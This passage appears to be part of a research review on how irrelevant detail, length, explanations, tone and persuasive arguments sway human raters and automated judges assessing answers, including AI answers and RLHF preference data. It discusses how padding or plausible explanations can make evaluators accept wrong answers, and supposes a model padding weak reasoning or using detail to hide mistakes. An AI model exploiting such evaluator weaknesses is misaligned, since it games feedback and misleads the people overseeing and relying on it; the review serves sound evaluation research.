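The experiments on seductive details measure learning, but evaluators have to detect errors. The students answered questions from memory, whereas an evaluator can reread the answer being judged. Transfer questions come closest to checking an argument. One was why it matters for a coral's energy supply that it settles in sunlit water, and a reader who could not answer that might well miss a mistake in an explanation of the same point. But people looking for mistakes read differently from people studying for a test, and may be quicker to dismiss an aside. Seductive details could plausibly lower discriminability, but these experiments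 did not test whether they do.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues asked whether irrelevant brain science makes poor explanations of human behaviour seem better. For each of 18 psychological findings, they wrote a good explanation and a circular one, which only restated the finding, plus a version of each with irrelevant neuroscience added. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example about the curse of knowledge, which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one is that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging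 what they know themselves. The neuroscience versions add that brain scans trace the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe known to be involved in self-knowledge.

The good and circular explanations contained the same neuroscience, so within the experiment its likelihood ratio was 1. Few studies meet the definition of irrelevant detail so exactly. Unlike people judging AI answers, participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3, and did not have to decide whether it was true.

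Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course, and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, which narrowed the gap between good and circular ones. It did not raise experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. An expert can reasonably mark down an otherwise correct explanation for including something useless.

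The neuroscience also made the explanations longer, and readers may simply have preferred longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested the effects of length and neuroscience separately in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. They shortened the neuroscience explanations and lengthened the others with superfluous wording about psychology, so that each kind had a long and a short version. More than 300 undergraduates and online workers rated explanations of four findings. The table gives the average ratings.

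| Comparison | Lower-rated version | Higher-rated version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular or good | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Without or with neuroscience | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Short or long | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Adding neuroscience to an explanation and making it longer each independently raised its ratings, by about a third as much as replacing a circular explanation with a real one. Individual ratings varied widely, so each effect was only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

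The effect of length is more relevant to AI systems, because the extra words in the long versions without neuroscience were also padding. Filler about psychology apparently raised ratings about as much as brain science did. But the experiment had no versions lengthened with useful material, so it cannot show whether people liked the filler or would have liked any extra text. The effect also appeared only among women, and Weisberg and colleagues had no explanation for this. In an earlier experiment, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings but irrelevant social psychology did not.

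In a second experiment, about 260 people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said they were equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. Neuroscience therefore made people worse at telling the explanations apart when only the weaker one contained it, but not when both did. Undergraduates accounted for most of the drop. Among online workers, adding neuroscience to only the circular explanation made no significant difference compared with having none in either. If this pattern holds for AI answers, a model that pads all its answers equally would do little harm to comparisons between them, but one that pads mainly when its reasoning is weak would do much more.

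Participants also explained their choices, and many treated the neuroscience as a merit. They counted it in an explanation's favour in 84% of the justifications that mentioned the brain, and one participant wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". Others were not persuaded, including an undergraduate who objected that naming the frontal lobe only identified where the processing took place.

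Technical vocabulary does not seem to explain the appeal of irrelevant science. In their third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that used terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe" with versions that described brain scans and brain areas in plain words. Participants rated the two about the same. Removing jargon from an AI system's answer might therefore leave it just as appealing.

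Brain images do not explain the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience either. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that brain images made scientific reasoning more persuasive, but Weisberg and colleagues list four later papers that failed to replicate the finding. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added a brain image to explanations that already contained irrelevant neuroscience, and ratings did not rise further. Because the effect does not depend on images, the research is more applicable to chatbots, whose explanations are mostly text.

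### Other sciences and meaningless mathematics

If people are drawn only to neuroscience, the effect would matter little for most AI answers. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, proposed that people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes. They ordered six fields from social science at the top, through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry, to physics at the bottom. Each explanation either stayed within its own field or included irrelevant information from the field below.

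In one example from an experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but also when another male is near. The good explanation is that they are defending their territory, and the circular one is that they are seeking mates and that this behaviour is common in mating season. The researchers wrote each explanation with and without added chemistry, in this case the fact that aggression is associated with elevated testosterone. They kept the four versions within four words of each other by adding other filler to those without chemistry, such as a remark that head-bobbing is typical of the species. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of padding and does not show how either compares with a shorter explanation.

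The 259 participants gave explanations that drew on the next more basic field an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those that did not. Within individual fields, the difference was statistically significant for psychology and marginal for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, adding psychology lowered the average rating from 1.13 to 0.90.

Prestige does not explain all of these results. Participants ranked neuroscience above biology for rigour, difficulty and prestige, yet adding biology to explanations in neuroscience tended to raise ratings. A preference for more basic processes fits that result better, but it does not explain why adding psychology made explanations in social science less appealing.

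It is also debatable whether the added information was irrelevant. Experts confirmed that it explained nothing further, but a reader could reasonably think that testosterone is part of why lizards threaten each other. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) acknowledge in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* that the additions may have improved the explanations in some way.

In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) report three later preregistered online experiments that used similar and in some cases identical materials. They did not find the preference in any of them. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. Since the original results for most individual sciences were only marginal, the wider preference is now in doubt.

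Mathematics may have an appeal of its own. Weisberg and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eriksson, who added bogus mathematical terms to abstracts of papers on biology and social science. Participants rated the abstracts more highly when they included the mathematics. Unlike a true but irrelevant fact, meaningless mathematics gives readers who recognise it as meaningless a reason to trust the author less. Readers who cannot follow it may assume that it makes sense and that the author is good at mathematics. An AI system that adds an equation to its answer could benefit from the same assumption.

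### How well the effect holds up

Väth and colleagues observed the effect from 2008 to 2022 in a lecture for biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen, where one of them used the curse-of-knowledge example. Each student received one of the four explanations on a slip of paper and rated it from −2 to 2. These are the average ratings for the 887 students.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
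|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The neuroscience sentence lowered the good explanation's rating by 0.55 points and raised the circular one's by only 0.11, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.87 to 0.21. This looks more like dilution than seductive allure, since both ratings moved toward a point between them. Biology students might be harder to impress with brain scans than the novices in the 2008 study, or the result might be specific to this example. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, many more than in several of the original experiments.

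The lecture results led Väth and colleagues to run a preregistered online study using all 18 findings. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from 430, who ranged from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Participants again rated good explanations higher than circular ones. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise rose. In their statistical model, the effect disappeared slightly above the level of a natural sciences degree, and for neuroscientists the extra sentence lowered ratings.

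In this study, expertise protected people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, but it didn't make them clearly better at recognising circular explanations. Some experts gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. The choice of example also affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did, so a study with only a few examples can easily mislead.

In 2008, Weisberg's team found that adding neuroscience mainly helped bad explanations, which would make good and bad ones harder to tell apart. In their online study, Väth and colleagues found no reliable difference between its effects on good and circular explanations, which looks more like general leniency. Hopkins and colleagues found a larger benefit for bad explanations among online workers but not among undergraduates. Stricter instructions to raters would correct general leniency, but they wouldn't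 make good and bad explanations easier to tell apart.

The evidence on whether irrelevant neuroscience raises ratings is broader. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,800 participants. On average, neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect, though results varied substantially between experiments. The effect was stronger with text than with brain images, and stronger when participants could compare material with and without neuroscience than when each saw only one version.

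The size of the effect also depended on what participants had to judge. Neuroscience raised their satisfaction and sense of understanding more than it changed jury verdicts or how convincing they found the material. This suggests that irrelevant science in an AI system's answer would shift ratings of the answer's quality more than judgments of its correctness. RLHF preference data may be especially exposed to this effect, because raters typically see two answers side by side.

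## How people judge AI answers that come with more detail

The experiments on dilution and irrelevant science mostly used text that researchers had written. In more recent experiments, people read answers from language models with different amounts of supporting text. More text usually makes people more willing to believe an answer, but often makes them little better at spotting mistakes. In most of these experiments, though, the extra text argues for the answer, so few come close to testing irrelevant detail.

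### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's responses and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

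To test the effect of length, the researchers showed 179 of the participants nine kinds of response. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers told the model to use as few words as possible for the short explanations and gave no instruction about length for the long ones. The median lengths of the long and short explanations were 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5, 95 and 24 for GPT-4o, and 64 and 24 for PaLM 2. Responses without reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", had a median of nine words.

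Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones. The evidence for both increases was strong. The data were more than 100 times more likely if short explanations raised confidence than if they made no difference, and 25 times more likely if long explanations raised it further than if they didn't.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The average AUC was 0.57 for responses without reasons and 0.54 for those with long explanations, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. If the signal detection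 model with equally wide curves applies, these values correspond to a d′ of about 0.25 and 0.14, compared with 1.1 for the evaluator in the earlier worked example.

The extra text therefore made people more lenient but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It is harder to say whether it made them worse at this, because they were already close to chance. One reason they did so poorly is that the experiment assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's actual confidence. People did better in the subset of ratings where the wording roughly matched the model's internal confidence.

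Some of the additional words were useful. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. One of the short explanations included the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions. The long explanation included the correct reason, which is that carts that stick together move at the same velocity. It also included the fact that their different masses rule out equal momentum and equal kinetic energy. A reader who knows some physics would be right to trust the longer version more.

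Most participants did not know enough to use such reasons. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging answers in it, although they were not experts like the neuroscientists in Väth and colleagues' study.

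All three models are old, and current ones would get most of these questions right. Their wrong answers would be rarer but not necessarily easier to notice. The effect of length may also occur with newer models, since it depends at least as much on how people read an explanation as on which model wrote it.

### When length is a sensible clue

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. They cite a similar result from peer review, where longer reviews seemed more persuasive even when they contained the same information.

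It can be sensible to trust a longer answer, because people who know a subject can usually say more about it than people who are guessing. If people give long explanations twice as often when they are right as when they are wrong, a long explanation should double the odds that the answer is correct. Length can also be a sign of effort, which often goes with accuracy.

This reasoning fails if the writer can produce a long explanation just as easily for a wrong answer. In the experiment, the researchers set each explanation's length regardless of whether the answer was right, so length had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence either way. Participants could not have known this, and they may have applied a rule that works fairly well for people to a language model. Outside the experiment, length could even be evidence that an answer is wrong, if a model writes more when a question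 is hard.

Treating length as a sign of knowledge may be reasonable in other settings, but an evaluator who becomes more confident whenever an AI's explanation is long will accept more wrong answers. If people rely on length only because they think it reflects knowledge, they should stop once they learn it doesn't. Steyvers and colleagues did not test whether they do. Kemmelmeier's experiments on dilution give some reason to doubt it, because irrelevant facts still affected judgments even when people were told to separate them from relevant ones.

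### Whether wrong answers gain as much as right ones

An explanation that makes people more trusting can still be useful if it raises their trust in right answers more than in wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Participants saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, then answered a question with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was, so the presence of an explanation was no evidence that Theta was right, though the content of the explanation might be.

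When Theta was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised the share of participants who agreed with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. When Theta was wrong, agreement rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The increase for wrong answers was less than half the increase for right ones, but Kim and colleagues did not report this difference as statistically significant. In signal detection terms, participants became clearly more lenient (c fell from −0.61 to −0.86). Sensitivity (d′) rose from −0.33 to −0.17 but remained negative, so participants were still more likely to agree with wrong answers than with right ones.

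Participants' opinions of the responses changed much more than their answers did. On a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, explanations raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also lowered the share of participants who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question after seeing a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%. The same pattern appeared with irrelevant neuroscience. People who rate AI answers may therefore score a wrong answer with a plausible explanation almost as highly as a right answer with a sound one.

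Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. With only three inconsistent explanations, the gap might reflect the particular questions. Still, it suggests that irrelevant detail could help a system hide its mistakes. An argument for a false conclusion has to include relevant claims, and a careful reader may notice that they contradict each other, but a true sentence about when Brazil became independent could not have exposed the mistake.

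Links to sources were more useful than explanations. Adding three links to an answer with no explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Most of the linked pages were accurate and relevant, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding the right answer, but only 119 of the 308 participants opened any. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and links, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

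Explanations can also make right answers less believable. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to 100 common-sense questions. For each question, they asked GPT-4o to argue for and against the correct answer, and for and against one incorrect answer. Participants rated how plausible an answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers shown without arguments.

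Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 points on the two sets of questions, and lowered the ratings of right ones by 0.26 and 0.44. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on one set, and from 1.9 to 1.1 on the other. For example, one question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private and that people associate them with comfort and quiet, which most readers would already know.

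Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Grice's maxims. People do not usually argue for something obvious, so readers who see an argument that an answer is plausible may infer that it is only plausible. If readers found every argument moderately convincing, averaging would also move both ratings toward the middle, as in the dilution experiments. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the difference could come from having different raters.

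Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Another saw explanations that a second model had written to justify them, and a third saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working toward an answer. Each group had 25 people.

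According to the paper's abstract, explanations and reasoning traces raise acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". In the detailed results, however, acceptance rose considerably more for right answers than for wrong ones. Participants who saw only the answers accepted about 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. These figures were 75% and 58% with explanations, and 76% and 55% with reasoning traces. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the difference between the increases could be due to chance.

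The table compares the three experiments. Each figure is the change after the researchers added an explanation or supporting argument.

| Experiment and measure | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, agreement | +11.0 points | +4.6 points |
| Kim and colleagues, rating of the justification (1 to 7) | +2.94 | +2.70 |
| Palta and colleagues, plausibility of answers about social situations (1 to 5) | −0.26 | +0.47 |
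| Palta and colleagues, plausibility of answers about general knowledge (1 to 5) | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Palod and colleagues, acceptance with an explanation | +14 points | +5 points |
| Palod and colleagues, acceptance with a reasoning trace | +15 points | +2 points |

Readers' prior knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. People find common-sense questions easy, so an argument can add little and can easily mislead them. Even a small hint in the explanation can help them on exam problems they cannot solve. The effect of giving both sides fits this account. Palod and colleagues showed another group arguments for and against each answer, and this group accepted more right answers (68%) and fewer wrong ones (47%) than people who saw no explanation. When Palta and colleagues gave both sides of a common-sense question, ratings of right answers fell by about 0.7 points and ratings of wrong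 answers barely changed, which made the two harder to tell apart.

Experience with AI may also affect how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. People with no previous experience of AI who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

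### True information that does not explain the decision

The experiment closest to a test of padding used a simple predictive model rather than a chatbot. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model of who would pass the bar exam, which predicted that Black male law graduates would fail and all other graduates would pass. "Trust junk", a term they borrowed from earlier work, is material in an explanation that has no meaningful connection to how a model works but makes people trust it.

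Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the system's prediction and a note about who had developed the system. A second group also saw statistics on the system's accuracy. A third saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it revealed that the system used only race and gender.

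People who saw all the information agreed with the system 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also followed it more often when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No participant worked out exactly how the system made its predictions.

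However, some of the added information was relevant to the participants' task, which was to predict whether each candidate would pass. The profiles of similar candidates showed whether those people had actually passed, which is evidence about the candidate but not about the system. Nearly 95% of the candidates in the original data passed, so participants who saw similar people passing had good reason to predict a pass, and would then usually agree with the system. Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the conclusion being drawn, and these details were far more relevant to whether a candidate would pass than to whether the system was fair.

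The results on fairness are therefore more informative, though they are weaker. Participants given more information rated the system's racial fairness at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 or slightly less among those given the least. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ reliably between the groups. The accuracy statistics were also selective, so they could mislead people in ways that an irrelevant fact could not. The system was right 93.7% of the time, but someone who predicted that every candidate would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

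In an older study, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people used text classifiers of varying accuracy, some of which came with random explanations unrelated to their decisions. No kind of explanation raised the trust people reported, and adding one to the most accurate classifier lowered it. Random explanations probably look wrong, whereas the charts in Correll and colleagues' experiment looked carefully made. If so, irrelevant material may need to look relevant to raise trust.

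### Tone and style

An AI system can also change how it presents an answer without adding evidence. Researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia tested how this affects people's judgments in a study of 477 people, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants thought they were helping to test a health assistant, which gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. In one case, it claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false claims more credible when the style was more conversational.

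The researchers also gave some participants a button to verify the answer. Nearly half of them clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so this comparison may exaggerate the button's benefit. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce trust by itself.

McVerry describes no condition in which the assistant gave correct information. The experiment therefore can't show whether a conversational style makes people more trusting of everything or worse at recognising false claims.

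In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with an AI chatbot. Users were less susceptible to its false statements when it was polite. Politeness and chattiness are different things, so this result is compatible with the one on chattiness, but together they make it risky to generalise about the effect of a pleasant tone.

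People judging ordinary AI answers see style and detail together. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) chose between two answers to the same question, one of which was objectively better. Many preferred the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. This preference is partly reasonable, because clear and practical advice is useful even when another answer is more accurate. But it could still be a problem for RLHF, since reward models learn from choices like these.

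### Persuasion with relevant claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that language models are persuasive because they can present a lot of relevant evidence, whereas padding adds irrelevant detail. In conversation, a model can answer each doubt with another fact or argument. If the facts are true and representative, people should change their minds.

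But the evidence a model gives may be false. Across four experiments, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The conversations changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard it debunked. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs.

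When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive. This suggests that much of their effect came from false claims. The same instruction would do little to reduce padding, because padding can be entirely true.

A limit on length would cut good evidence as well as padding, and someone who knows little about a conspiracy theory may need many facts to judge it. An evaluator who distrusted every detailed answer would also dismiss good evidence.

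### What each experiment varied

The table sorts the experiments by the main difference between the versions that people saw. Most changed something else at the same time.

| Mainly varied | Experiment | Versions compared | What else changed or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Steyvers and colleagues | Long explanation, short explanation or none | The number and quality of the reasons |
| Quantity of claims | Kim and colleagues | With or without an explanation, and with or without sources | Length |
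| Quantity of claims | Palta and colleagues | No argument, an argument for, an argument against, or both | Length, and the group of raters |
| Quantity of claims | Palod and colleagues | Answer alone, or with a trace, a summary or an explanation | Length and style |
| Quantity of claims | Correll and colleagues | Three amounts of true information | Length, and relevance to the task |
| Form of explanation | *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | Text, bar charts, highlights or none | The amount of information |
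| Relevance | *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* | Meaningful explanation, random explanation or none | How sensible the explanation looked |
| Fluency and manner | The Penn State experiment | More or less conversational | Possibly length |
| Fluency and manner | Pak and colleagues | More or less polite | Possibly length |
| Overall quality | *Trust Me on This* | A better and a worse answer | Clarity, detail and usefulness |
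| Side and truth of claims | Costello and colleagues | For or against a conspiracy, with or without an instruction to be accurate | Which arguments the model used |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of irrelevant detail in a chatbot's answer. The 2019 experiment came closest to varying only relevance, but it tested explanations of a text classifier's decisions, and people could probably see that the random explanations made no sense. Correll and colleagues added plausible, mostly irrelevant material, but they had no version that added the same amount of relevant material.

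There seems to be no published experiment in which people judge AI answers of equal length, some with relevant sentences added and others with irrelevant ones. The experiments on irrelevant science by Weisberg, Hopkins and their colleagues controlled for length, but participants rated how good an explanation was, not whether an AI system's answer was correct. It is therefore unclear whether the long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment raised confidence because they gave more reasons or simply because they were longer.

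## What automated judges do with irrelevant and plausible text

Automated judges supply much of the feedback that developers use in training, so their weaknesses can shape a model even if people don't share them. Automated judges also allow cleaner experiments. A person who has judged a bare answer may remember it when a padded version appears, so researchers often show each version to a different group. A language model has no memory of earlier trials, so researchers can give the same judge the same answer with dozens of explanations.

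But results on automated judges do not show how people behave. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five automated judges with two people on 30 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other had headings, bullet points and bold type. The two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five automated judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap is a reason for caution in applying results from automated judges to people.

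### Explanations that fit the answer and explanations that do not

Cai and colleagues built the JUPE benchmark to isolate the effect of an explanation. They kept the image, the question and the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying text. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each judge saw the image but no answer key, and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

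One question was which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per capita in the final year, and the answer was Ethiopia. The plain explanation was that Pakistan's line ended lowest and Ethiopia's just above it. The step-by-step version was the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini produced with its answer. For each persuasive version, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, expert endorsement or threats. The empty text mentioned "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without naming anything on the chart. The mismatched text was step-by-step reasoning about a different chart, which showed a rise in Tajikistan's share of a disease burden.

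The table gives averages for the 14 judges. As before, a lower c means more leniency and a higher d′ means better discrimination.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
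| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Both lowered the rejection rate for right answers by nearly as much. The judges accepted answers more readily, but their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) did not clearly change. Steyvers and colleagues found much the same in people who read longer explanations. For plain explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction is possible.

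The explanations also changed verdicts that had seemed firm. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation, once a plausible explanation was added. They accepted only 10% when empty text was added instead.

Persuasive language added nothing on average. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each technique produced, and these ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect on the judges. Threats lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 points, and packing in as much information as possible lowered it by 14.4.

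Individual judges varied widely around these averages. Among the eight open-source models, rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points. It fell less for four of the six commercial models, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted about the same way to plausible and empty text. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even with empty text, but on a second set of images it too rejected fewer wrong answers when it saw explanations.

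Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive arguments for wrong ones. The judges correctly answered 93% of 70 easier questions on their own. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was attached and 77% when a persuasive one was. GPT-5.4 mini got 98.5% of these questions right, but its rejection rate still fell by about seven percentage points after it read the arguments.

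Cai and colleagues set the commercial judges to reason as little as the providers allowed, which may have made them easier to mislead. But when six open-source judges had to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 8 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points without this requirement. The effect grew to between 20 and 23 points when the explanation and answer formed a single response, as they usually do in a chatbot's reply.

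### Where irrelevant but on-topic detail falls

In this benchmark, text that appeared to support the particular answer made judges more likely to accept it, but text that was plainly off the subject did not. Fluency alone cannot explain the difference, because mismatched reasoning made judges far more likely to reject the answer even though people rated the reasoning as readable (4.1 out of 5, compared with about 4.8 for the plausible explanations). The presence of an explanation cannot explain it either, because empty text shifted judges slightly toward rejection.

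Both comparisons are imperfect tests of irrelevance. Reasoning about another chart often points to a different answer, so a judge could take it as a sign of an error. The empty text ended with the claim that a conclusion was possible "with moderate confidence", which may have encouraged doubt. Still, the results for the empty text show no sign of dilution. If it had weakened the judges' impressions of good and bad answers alike, discriminability should have fallen, but it did not.

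Padding in real answers usually falls between these cases. Unlike the empty text and the mismatched reasoning, a mention of Mercury's 88-day orbit gives a specific fact about the planet in the answer, but that fact does not support the answer. JUPE has no explanations of this kind. It also has none that add irrelevant sentences to an already plausible explanation, which is how padding normally appears.

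If judges respond only to support for the answer, the orbit should have no effect. If they respond to any specific text that fits the question, the orbit could make them more lenient. Cai and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. They used a separate language model to estimate how strongly each explanation implied its answer. The average was 0.70 for plain explanations and 0.49 for step-by-step reasoning, but the step-by-step reasoning lowered rejection slightly more. An explanation may therefore need to appear to support its answer to some degree, but stronger support may not make judges more lenient.

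Another test used questions about objects in photographs, and half of the answers were correct. Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object each answer named, whether or not the answer was right, so the presence of a box was no evidence of correctness. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers with no explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with a plain explanation and a box. But the box was not pure padding, because the prompt described it as visual evidence for the answer and its position could help a judge find the object and check the answer.

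Studies of other automated judges also have mixed results. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested their company's own system for scoring students' short written responses to workplace and study dilemmas. They added text to 545 responses and scored them again. Adding a sentence that restated the dilemma made the average response 77% longer but barely changed the average score, from 3.11 to 3.12 out of 5. The restatement was on-topic but irrelevant, so this is a fairly direct example of padding that did not help. Repeating the whole response lowered the average score to 2.82.

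A stock sentence promising to be "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" did raise the students' average slightly, to 3.28. The sentence was not strictly irrelevant, because the test measured personal and professional skills. Walsh and Ivan designed their system to look for particular behaviours, and a restated dilemma contains none of them. Such text may be more likely to earn a better rating from a judge that gives a general verdict.

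Search engine developers use language models to judge whether a passage answers a user's query. A passage can share the query's words without answering it, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* that models consistently gave such passages inflated scores, often with high confidence. The scores could also be highly sensitive to a passage's length and to superficial word cues.

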